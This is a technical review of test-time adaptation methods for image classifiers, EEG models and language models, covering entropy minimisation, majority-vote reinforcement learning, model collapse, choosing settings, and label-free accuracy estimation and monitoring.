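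Single-image adaptation has to be repeated for every picture. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Farina and colleagues measured 0.57 seconds and 17.7 GB of memory per image for TPT, against 0.06 seconds and 1.4 GB for ZERO. TPT needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because each step backpropagates through the text encoder for every class name. DiffTPT, which uses an image generator to make more varied views, took 21 seconds per image in Huang and colleagues' tests and was less accurate than TPT on natural shifts. Even ZERO runs the image encoder 64 times per picture, whereas MABN or VDPG adapts once and then processes each picture a single time.

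## Adapting language models from a few unlabelled prompts

Language models are also used in new domains. For example, a farm advice service might have a few dozen unanswered questions from growers in a new region, many of whose terms are local. It wants to use them to improve the model's answers to these and later questions. As with photographs, the questions don't determine the right answers without some further assumption.

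A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Choosing each token is therefore a classification, so entropy minimisation applies directly, with one entropy per token. A developer can also train the model to predict the text of the questions, or sample many answers to a question and reward the model for giving the most common one.

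If a model scores better after such training, it may have learned something about the new domain, such as the growers' vocabulary. The training may also have helped it use an ability it already had, for instance by getting it to finish its answers in the expected format. In that case, prompts from another domain would have worked about as well.

### Lowering perplexity on the prompts

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens it is

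$$P(x;\Theta)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t};\Theta)\Big)$$

If the model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had given four tokens equal probability each time.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, lower this quantity on the target prompts. Their method, TLM, freezes the model and trains a low-rank adapter $\Delta\Theta$. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the update is

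$$\Delta\Theta\leftarrow\Delta\Theta-\eta\,S(x)\,\nabla_{\Delta\Theta}P(x;\Theta+\Delta\Theta),\qquad S(x)=\begin{cases}0.1\,P(x)/P_0 & \text{if } P(x)>P_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $P_0=e^3$, or about 20. A prompt with a perplexity of 40 has a weight of 0.2, and TLM skips a prompt with a perplexity of 15. EATA's filter for image classifiers does the opposite and skips the inputs on which the model is uncertain. The difference makes sense, because EATA trains on the model's own guesses, while the tokens of a prompt are known.

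Predicting the question $x$ better doesn't necessarily improve the answer $y$. As in test-time training, the gradients of the auxiliary objective, $\log p(x)$, and the main objective, $\log p(y\mid x)$, must have a positive inner product. Hu and colleagues found that the product was not negative in 98.75% of 400 batches, each with 50 question-answer pairs. But averaging over 50 pairs can hide many individual disagreements, and the check requires the answers.

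They adapted on 5,000 prompts per domain, far more than a few, and scored the answers to those same prompts. The table gives ROUGE scores, multiplied by 100, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Domain | Unadapted | Tent | TLM | TLM, answering as it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 24.5 | 7.8 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| Agriculture | 8.3 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
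| Medicine | 12.7 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Finance | 23.3 | 3.7 | 32.4 | 24.6 |

A model can raise its ROUGE score by changing the style or length of its answers, without learning more about the subject. The datasets also make the ROUGE gains less convincing, because ChatGPT wrote the medical reference answers and the finance set includes general requests, such as one for a Halloween outfit. Questions with a single correct answer give stronger evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, TLM raised the same model's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.7%. The gain was 13.4 points for a smaller Llama and only 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

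The last column of the table is closer to the case where only a few prompts are available, because the model answers the early questions after little or no adaptation. In that column, most of the gain disappears in medicine and finance, but not in agriculture.

Of the signals in this section, perplexity seems most likely to adapt a model to a domain, because the prompts contain text that the model didn't write. One could test this directly by adapting a model on geography prompts and measuring the effect on medicine, much as Wu and colleagues swapped parameters between cameras.

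### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. For each unlabelled problem, the algorithm does the following:

1. Sample 64 solutions and extract the final answer from each.
2. Treat the most common answer, $y^*$, as the label.
3. Give a solution $y$ a reward $r(y,y^*)$ of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
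4. Use 32 of the solutions to estimate the gradient in

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y,y^*)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's distribution over solutions to problem $x$. The update raises the probability of solutions with above-average rewards and lowers that of the rest.

Suppose the model samples eight solutions, of which five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The average reward is 5/8. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the model as choosing directly among these three answers through a softmax, with probabilities equal to their shares of the sample. One step on the logits with a learning rate of 1 gives:

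| Answer | Samples | Reward | Reward minus average | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −0.625 | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | 12.5% | 10.3% |

Accuracy on this problem rises from 62.5% to 70.6% if the right answer is 12, but falls from 25.0% to 19.1% if it is 15. The update is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the right answer.

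Repeating the update makes the majority unanimous. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the most that one round can do when a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its previous version. If the majority answer has probability $p$, its new probability is at most

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, five full rounds raise the probability of the answer 12 from 62.5% to 99.6%. Each round of real training makes only part of the full update, but He and colleagues prove that $p$ approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

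Drawing more samples doesn't correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by sampling too few solutions from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. With two possible answers, voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time, as with ZERO's votes among crops. If the model is right only 40% of the time, going from 9 samples to 65 raises the chance that the vote is wrong from 73% to about 95%. The paper's method makes more cautious updates where the vote is split, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. It can't detect a decisive majority that is wrong, which takes outside information, such as the checks by external tools in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

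### Results of majority-vote training

Zuo and colleagues adapted each model on a benchmark's own problems and then measured its accuracy on them, so the support set and the query set were the same. AIME 2024 and AMC are school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The figures are accuracies in per cent before and after adaptation:

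| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is adaptation from a few inputs, but it takes a lot of compute. Generating 64 solutions per problem in each of 80 passes comes to more than 150,000 solutions.

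Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority answer was right on only 37% of the AIME problems. Zuo and colleagues explain the gain partly by "lucky hits", in which the label is wrong but a wrong solution still gets the correct reward of 0 because it differs from the label. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so 92% of the rewards were correct. However, for a model with 12.9% accuracy, a rule that gave every solution 0 would be correct about 87% of the time and teach the model nothing.

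A better explanation is that the errors from wrong labels largely cancel over a few dozen problems. Each wrong label pushes the shared parameters in a direction specific to its problem, while the correct labels push in a common direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers on five models and found that the expected updates pointed in the same direction, to within measurement error. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority vote was wrong on 76, and the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of those.

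The errors don't cancel out when they are correlated. Randomly flipping 30% of the true rewards preserved the direction of the update, but flipping about the same share based on solution length made the update point slightly away from the correct direction. A new domain could easily produce correlated errors. For example, if the model thinks a local crop name refers to a different plant, it will repeat that mistake on every question about the crop.

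### Lowering entropy from a single example

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, use one prompt. The model generates solutions to it, and the loss is the average entropy over the set $I$ of generated tokens:

$$L=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}H_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$. Training takes ten gradient steps, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L$, with batches of 64. The paper's example prompt is a question about how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail.

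On six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and programming, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 29.2 to 51.1. This matched the best of the models they compared it with, which had trained on 129,000 examples. Results for other models were much less impressive:

| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
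| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained by reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 44.5 |

Although the loss needs no label, Gao and colleagues used labels to choose the prompt. They picked the problem on which the model's success varied most between attempts. If the model succeeds with probability $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0.5$, and measuring $q$ requires the answer. Even with identical settings, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks could differ by a factor of two between random seeds, and their main comparison of models reports peak performance. Someone with one unlabelled prompt from a new domain couldn't choose the prompt or the best run this way.

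In Gao and colleagues' tests, performance peaked at around step 10 and then fell, even as the loss kept falling. Press and colleagues describe the same rise and fall in image classifiers. Too many updates may also explain why Tent did so badly in Hu and colleagues' tests, where it processed 5,000 prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute Tent's poor results to entropy minimisation not accounting for how each token depends on earlier ones, but Gao and colleagues' loss treats tokens similarly and still helped for about ten steps.

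### A new domain, or an ability the model already had?

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a problem about wind on a sail raised its score on a programming benchmark from 48.9 to 65.1. The problem contains no information about programming, so the gain can't be adaptation to the domain of the prompt. The model must already have been able to solve many of the programming problems, and the training made it do so more reliably.

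Much of the gain from majority voting looks similar. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and adapted the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each level separately. Before adaptation, the model got 25.9% of the easiest problems right and 36.3% of those in the middle level, a pattern that a lack of mathematical skill doesn't easily explain. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After adaptation, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%, likely because the model had learned to stop and state its answer. On the hardest level, where format matters less and skill more, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

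Wilson and colleagues' training runs separate the two effects more clearly. Twenty steps of majority-vote training on other problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-solution accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, but raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 solutions by only about 2.5 points, from 74.7% to 77.2%. The model mostly became better at giving the answer it would already have chosen by vote. Training with true answers raised the majority's accuracy to 84.5%.

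Rewards that carry no information can also produce large gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The cause is still disputed. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

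As a control, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on exactly the same solutions and random rewards. The outcomes differed, and the difference must come from what each checkpoint had already learned.

Random rewards don't explain all the gains, since voting also raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 15.1 points. But voting adds no facts to the model, which fits the small changes on GPQA, where a model needs scientific knowledge. If the farm advice service's model doesn't know the local name of a crop disease, agreement among its guesses won't supply it.

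### Collapse and the number of prompts

The easiest way to earn a perfect majority-vote reward is to give the same answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. When the model was trained on 17,398 problems, its accuracy on other benchmarks at first kept up with that of a model trained on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by a fixed answer, which is the same failure as an image classifier labelling everything "empty".

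Collapse can leave a model's reasoning intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that collapse under majority voting on mathematics hardly changed performance on programming and general knowledge, but collapse under entropy-based rewards lowered it.

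He and colleagues found that tuning the settings delayed collapse but did not prevent it. With their most stable settings, Qwen3-1.7B-Base still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Using fewer problems did help. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Adapting on the 40 problems of an AMC benchmark was also stable, and it improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME.

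This is encouraging for few-shot use, but it is in tension with Wilson et al.'s account, in which errors cancel across many different problems and repeating the same problems is risky. He et al.'s explanation is that a model can memorise answers to 32 problems with only small changes to its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model had moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512.

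Their most extreme test supports this. They chose 32 problems on which the initial majority was nearly always wrong, and accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved. After 100 steps, however, the majority answers to those 32 problems were all wrong, and the model's samples agreed on them more and more. Someone who wanted answers to those problems would have lost the disagreement between samples, which was the only visible sign that the answers were doubtful.

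## When adaptation helps, when it harms, and how to tell without labels

An average over a whole benchmark can hide the cases in which adaptation makes a model worse. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Sreeja Guha Majumdar and Aratrika Saha looked separately at each of the 75 pairs of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They compared an unadapted network with three methods: new normalisation statistics, Tent and EATA. For each pair, every method started from the original parameters and went through 10,000 images in batches of 200. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

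| Severity | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

The methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points on average over all 75 pairs, but each did worse than the unadapted network on six or seven of them. All three methods lost accuracy on the three mildest levels of brightness and on the mildest fog, contrast and defocus blur. The unadapted network already classified at least 90% of these images correctly. The losses were small. Tent lost 1.1 points at the mildest brightness but raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0% on the heaviest impulse noise.

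Always adapting is clearly the better policy on this benchmark, but the benchmark weights every severity equally, and the shifts at real sites may be mostly mild. Moving to a new camera is more like a change in brightness than like impulse noise. Tent gained 28 points on the noise corruptions but only 5 on the weather group, which includes brightness and fog.

EATA's accuracy was within 0.09 points of new statistics alone on average, so its gradient steps did almost nothing. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its filter for unreliable images. The filter for redundant images seems a likelier cause. It skips an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities $p$ and the running average $\bar p$ exceeds 0.05. When that average is uniform over $K$ classes,

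$$\cos(p,\bar p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt K\,\|p\|}\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt K}$$

With ten classes, once EATA's average prediction is balanced, every new prediction has a similarity to it of at least 0.32, so EATA would skip practically every image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, and confident predictions can pass. A similarity threshold that suits one dataset can therefore stop EATA from adapting on another.

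They also varied the batch size, using six corruptions at severities 3 and 5:

| Batch size | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68.5 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| 128 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| 512 | 68.5 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.8 |

Re-estimating the statistics carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so its first row shows what 32 images can do, at least for those same 32 images. They give 13.8 of the 15.1 points that 512 images give. Tent's first row is much weaker evidence about small samples, because it comes from 313 successive updates.

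Tent's accuracy peaked at a batch size of 128 in 7 of the 12 combinations of corruption and severity. This may be because larger batches give better statistics but fewer gradient steps, though nobody tested this by varying the number of steps separately. The study used one network, one synthetic benchmark with equally common classes, and no batch size below 32.

### Natural shifts give smaller gains

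*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) tests seven methods on synthetic and natural shifts, with batches of ten images. The accuracies below are best cases because they come from settings chosen using all the target labels.

| Dataset | What changes | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | programmed corruption | 18.0 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 25.0 |
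| ImageNet-R | paintings, toys and other renditions | 36.2 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| DomainNet, 126 classes | style of image | 54.7 | 52.2 | 54.4 | 54.0 |

Tent gains 13.4 points on corruptions but almost nothing on new photographs, and it loses 2.5 points on DomainNet. AdaContrast, which fine-tunes all the weights with a self-supervised loss, was the only one of the seven methods to beat the unadapted network on DomainNet, reaching 56.5%. Adaptive risk minimisation also reduced performance on iWildCam and FMoW.

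Medical recordings give a similar picture with newer models. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, tested models pretrained on large collections of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They compared Tent with two other methods. SHOT keeps the final layer fixed and trains the feature extractor to make predictions that are confident on each input but varied overall. It needs the complete target set before it starts. T3A makes no gradient steps. It collects the features $z$ of confident target inputs in a set $S_k$ for each predicted class $k$, and uses their average as that class's weight vector:

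$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{z\in S_k}z,\qquad p(y=k\mid z)\propto e^{z^\top c_k}$$

One task was to identify sleep stages from electrodes in the ear, although the models' pretraining had used electrodes on the scalp. The figures are changes in balanced accuracy, in percentage points:

| Pretrained model | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
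| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |

T3A's best result was a gain of 18.9 points for REVE-Base on seizure detection. But on a dataset of normal and abnormal recordings, all three methods lowered performance. Changing the batch size between 64, 128 and 256 made no consistent difference. T3A's gains also depend on the metric. For REVE-Large on the ear recordings, balanced accuracy rose while the F1 score weighted by class frequency fell by 0.9 points, so T3A probably improved classification of rare sleep stages but worsened it for common ones.

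These shifts were milder than the change of electrodes suggests. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun trained a separate classifier on labelled recordings from each dataset and tested it on other patients from the same dataset. The classifier for ear recordings had therefore already learned from ear recordings, and only the patients were new at test time. Adaptation had less domain shift to correct, as with the mild corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but it could still do harm.

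### Class order and class mix

Most benchmarks present images in random order with equally common classes. Cameras don't, because they take bursts and because some animals are common. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, built tests with uneven classes, streams sorted by class and frames from videos, alongside ordinary random streams. They chose one group of settings for each method, the one with the best average over 12 validation scenarios on a ResNet-50. These are average accuracies over seven other scenarios, with batches of 16:

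| Network | Unadapted | Tent | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.3 | 28.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50, original release | 52.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-50, Torchvision release | 53.4 | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 66.2 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B | 67.7 | 54.0 | 71.2 |

Tent made every network worse. LAME, their own method, improved each one by about four points. It leaves the network alone and corrects the predictions for one batch at a time. If $q_i$ is the network's prediction for image $i$ and $w_{ij}$ measures how similar the features of images $i$ and $j$ are, LAME looks for corrected predictions $z_i$ that minimise

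$$\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^\top z_j$$

The first sum keeps each corrected prediction close to the original, and the second rewards similar images for having the same label. LAME repeats the following update until the predictions settle, scaling them to add up to 1 each time:

$$z_{ik}\;\propto\;q_{ik}\,\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big)$$

For example, in a burst of three pictures, the network might give "agouti" a probability of 0.9 in two and 0.4 in the third, where the animal has turned away. If every pair has a similarity of 1 and we leave out each picture's similarity to itself, one update raises the third picture's probability to 0.77.

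On streams that weren't random, LAME gained 6.7 points on average and up to 15 on ImageNet-V2. On random, balanced streams it did slightly worse than no correction. Cygert and colleagues later found the same, with losses of 0.2 to 0.5 points on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, DomainNet and CIFAR-100-C. LAME relies on neighbouring images often showing the same thing, and does little about a change of domain. It could suit a camera's bursts if the features respond to the animal. If they mostly respond to the background, every picture from the camera looks similar, and LAME may relabel a lone ocelot among agoutis as an agouti.

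Later methods combine this kind of correction with adaptation of the network. According to the survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), ROID estimates the class mix from the average prediction $\hat p$ of the batch and smooths it:

$$\bar p=\frac{\hat p+\gamma}{1+\gamma K}$$

With two classes, an average prediction of (0.9, 0.1) and $\gamma=0.1$, the estimate is (0.83, 0.17). ROID smooths more when the batch looks balanced. After smoothing, it favours the classes that seem common, whereas DSBR and CAMA push predictions towards balance. ROID's correction helps if 90% of the pictures really belong to one class, but strengthens the error if the 90% comes from prediction bias.

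In Schneider and colleagues' tests, new statistics barely helped when batches mixed domains. LAME doesn't solve this problem either, because you can't tell from the similarity between images what each one would look like without its corruption.

Stronger pretraining leaves less error to correct, but it doesn't make a given update safe. In the table, the transformer had the best accuracy before adaptation and still lost 13.7 points with Tent. In Niu and colleagues' tests, which used a different shift and different settings, Tent raised a vision transformer's accuracy by 17 points on ImageNet-C, even with images sorted by class. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that adaptation can further improve models that extra training data have already made robust. It also reports that updating all the weights works best for vision transformers, while updating only the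 affine parameters works best for convolutional networks.

### Choosing the learning rate and number of steps

The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same structure and similar accuracy, but with settings chosen for one, Tent lost 2 points of accuracy on that model and 25 on the other. Boudiaf and colleagues also tuned Tent for one validation scenario and ran it on the others, where accuracy fell as much as 66 points below the unadapted model's.

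Harm from adaptation may not be visible at deployment. One experiment tested entropy minimisation at three learning rates on a stream sorted by class. Entropy fell in all three runs, but accuracy collapsed in two of them, so no one could have told from entropy alone which run was working.

Published comparisons often avoid the problem by using labels to choose each method's settings. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of ten methods, used labels this way for all ten. This measures what a method could achieve, but it favours methods with many settings to tune. In Cygert and colleagues' tests, EATA ranked second when settings were chosen using labels, but it ranked below the simpler Tent under four of the five other selection rules.

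Their study is the most direct test of what a developer can do instead. For Tent, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum and let different rules pick one. The figures are the accuracies that resulted:

| How the settings were chosen | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6 | 18.0 | 54.7 |
| Lowest entropy on the target | 5.3 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
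| Most consistent predictions for altered copies | 59.6 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Best accuracy on labelled source images | 59.9 | 28.0 | 49.9 |
| Best accuracy on a different benchmark | 59.6 | 31.1 | 52.1 |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled target images | 59.2 | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| Best accuracy on all target labels | 60.2 | 31.4 | 52.2 |

The quantity a method optimises is evidently a poor basis for choosing that method's settings. Choosing by entropy failed badly for Tent, which minimises entropy, because the rule favours the run that has gone furthest towards collapse. Choosing by consistency worked fairly well for Tent, but for AdaContrast, which trains on consistency, it picked settings that gave 38.0% on CIFAR-100-C when 64.4% was possible.

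A hundred target labels usually brought a method within a point of its best result, though EATA on ImageNet-C still fell short by 3.7 points. So few labels are enough because they are mainly needed to rule out badly damaged models, which is easy. They are much less useful for deciding whether to adapt at all. On DomainNet, every rule in the table picked a version of Tent that was at least 2.5 points worse than no adaptation. If exactly one of the two models, adapted or unadapted, is correct on 15% of images, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 labelled images and about 11 with a dozen.

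Settings that work in a short run may also fail in a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C stream ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings chosen on another benchmark, compared with 60.4% with the best settings. Adapting once avoids this problem because the developer fixes the number of steps in advance.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends choosing all settings on a held-out group of ImageNet-C corruptions and keeping them fixed on other datasets. Someone with many labelled source cameras could match the real task more closely by holding some cameras back, adapting to a dozen pictures from each, and choosing the settings that work best on those cameras' remaining pictures. This requires no labels from the new site, but the new site must resemble the held-out ones.

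*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers outlining structures in medical scans, reports that results depend heavily on the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of layers updated. Entropy and consistency fluctuated too much under domain shift to guide these choices reliably, and performance was unstable from one medical centre to another.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

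A developer who could estimate accuracy without labels could use the estimate to choose settings and detect failures. Garg and colleagues' result, described earlier, means that any such estimate depends on an assumption about the shift. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model is unreliable on inputs where small random changes to the model alter its answers.

AETTA runs each image through the adapted model once normally and ten times with dropout, which sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero. The disagreement $D$ is the share of dropout runs that predict a different class from the normal run. If the dropout versions behave like independently trained models, and the share of them that predict a class matches the chance that the class is right, the expected disagreement equals the expected error.

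A collapsed model breaks the second assumption, because all its versions agree on the same wrong class. AETTA therefore increases the estimate when predictions concentrate on a few classes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}=\Big(\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log K}\Big)^{-3}D$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch and the dropout runs, and $H$ is its entropy. If $D$ is 20% and the entropy is 90% of its maximum, the estimated error is 27%. If the model has nearly collapsed and the entropy is 30% of its maximum, $D$ is multiplied by 37, so a disagreement of 3% raises the estimate to its limit of 100%.

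Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues tested this with six adaptation methods and batches of 64. The estimates missed the true accuracy of a batch by 5.1 points on average on CIFAR-10-C, 8.6 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C. The error was much larger for some combinations of method and dataset, such as 20.2 points for EATA on CIFAR-100-C. There is no bound on the error of an individual estimate.

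They also used the estimates to decide when to reset a model during a stream of changing corruptions. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across the six methods, compared with 8.7 points from resetting at every actual change of corruption. Most of the average gain came from Tent and EATA, which had been failing without resets and improved by 36.8 and 48.6 points. Three methods that had been working without resets lost 5 to 6 points each, so mistaken resets do lower accuracy.

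The formula fails with a dozen camera-trap pictures because it treats a concentrated set of predictions as a sign of failure, which makes sense only for a batch large and varied enough to contain most of the classes. If the model confidently and correctly identifies twelve different species, the average prediction has an entropy of $\log12$, less than half of the maximum $\log182$. The multiplier is then 9.2, and a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 46%. If the model correctly labels all twelve pictures "empty", the entropy is close to zero and the multiplier is enormous.

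### Monitoring an adapted model

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm meant to go off when the model's average error so far exceeds its error on source data by more than a set tolerance, such as five percentage points. The alarm is designed to have a known limit on false alarms.

The monitor flags an image when the model's highest class probability is too low. Every wrong prediction is either flagged or missed, so the error rate equals the share of images flagged, minus the share flagged although the prediction was right, plus the share that was wrong but not flagged. Only the first of these is visible at a new site. The monitor replaces the second with its value on labelled source images and drops the third, which gives a lower bound:

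$$\text{error}\;\ge\;P_{\text{target}}(\text{flagged})-P_{\text{source}}(\text{flagged and right})$$

Suppose the model gets 10% of source images wrong, and the monitor flags 7% of source images even though the model's predictions for them are right. If the monitor flags 40% of images at the new site, the model's error rate there is at least 33%.

The bound holds if the share of correct predictions that get flagged hasn't grown by more than the share of errors that go unflagged. This condition is weaker than requiring the model's probabilities to be accurate, but checking it requires target labels. In the experiments, it generally held after a short warm-up, but it failed throughout one stream, for an unadapted model under severe noise.

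The alarm also has to allow for sampling error, so it uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once throughout the stream. This lets the developer check after each batch without pushing the overall chance of a false alarm above a set limit. In the experiments, the limit was 20% for the whole stream. There is no similar guarantee that the monitor will detect a real problem in time.

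On ImageNet images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, which could be up to 1,600 images with batches of 64. It raised no alarm on unchanged ImageNet images, or on FMoW satellite images, where error rose over the years but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected Tent's collapse under a very high learning rate. For T3A, low confidence was a poor signal, and the distance from an image's features to the nearest class vector worked better.

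Schirmer and colleagues' monitor is based on confidence, but it can still catch a model that is confidently wrong because they reset the threshold for flagging after each update, using 1,000 labelled source images. A collapsed model gets nearly all of those images wrong too, so the best threshold becomes one that flags almost everything.

### What a few dozen pictures can show

A developer can try the monitor's idea on a small sample with a single check. Suppose the developer in the example above accepts an error of up to 15%. The bound then implies that at most 22% of pictures should be flagged. If the alarm goes off when at least six of 16 pictures are flagged, its false-alarm rate is at most 12%.

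| True share flagged | Error is at least | Alarm with 16 pictures | Alarm with 64 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 20% | 25% | about 48% |
| 40% | 33% | 67% | 98% |

With 64 pictures, the alarm goes off at 18 flags and has a false-alarm rate of about 15%. With 16 pictures, it would usually miss a doubling of the error from 10% to 20%, but would catch a rise to 33% about two times in three. The calculation assumes that the source rates are known exactly and that the pictures are independent. Pictures taken in a burst are not independent, so the alarm would do worse on them. The pictures should not be the ones the model adapted on, because adaptation may have made it unusually confident about them.

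An ecologist who adapts a model once, on a camera's first dozen pictures, can keep checking for failure as the camera takes more, because the monitor doesn't need labels for the new pictures. The median iWildCam camera contributes 194 pictures, and the monitor can detect a large failure before most of them have been taken. It does need labelled source images from the developer, which many adaptation methods are designed to do without.

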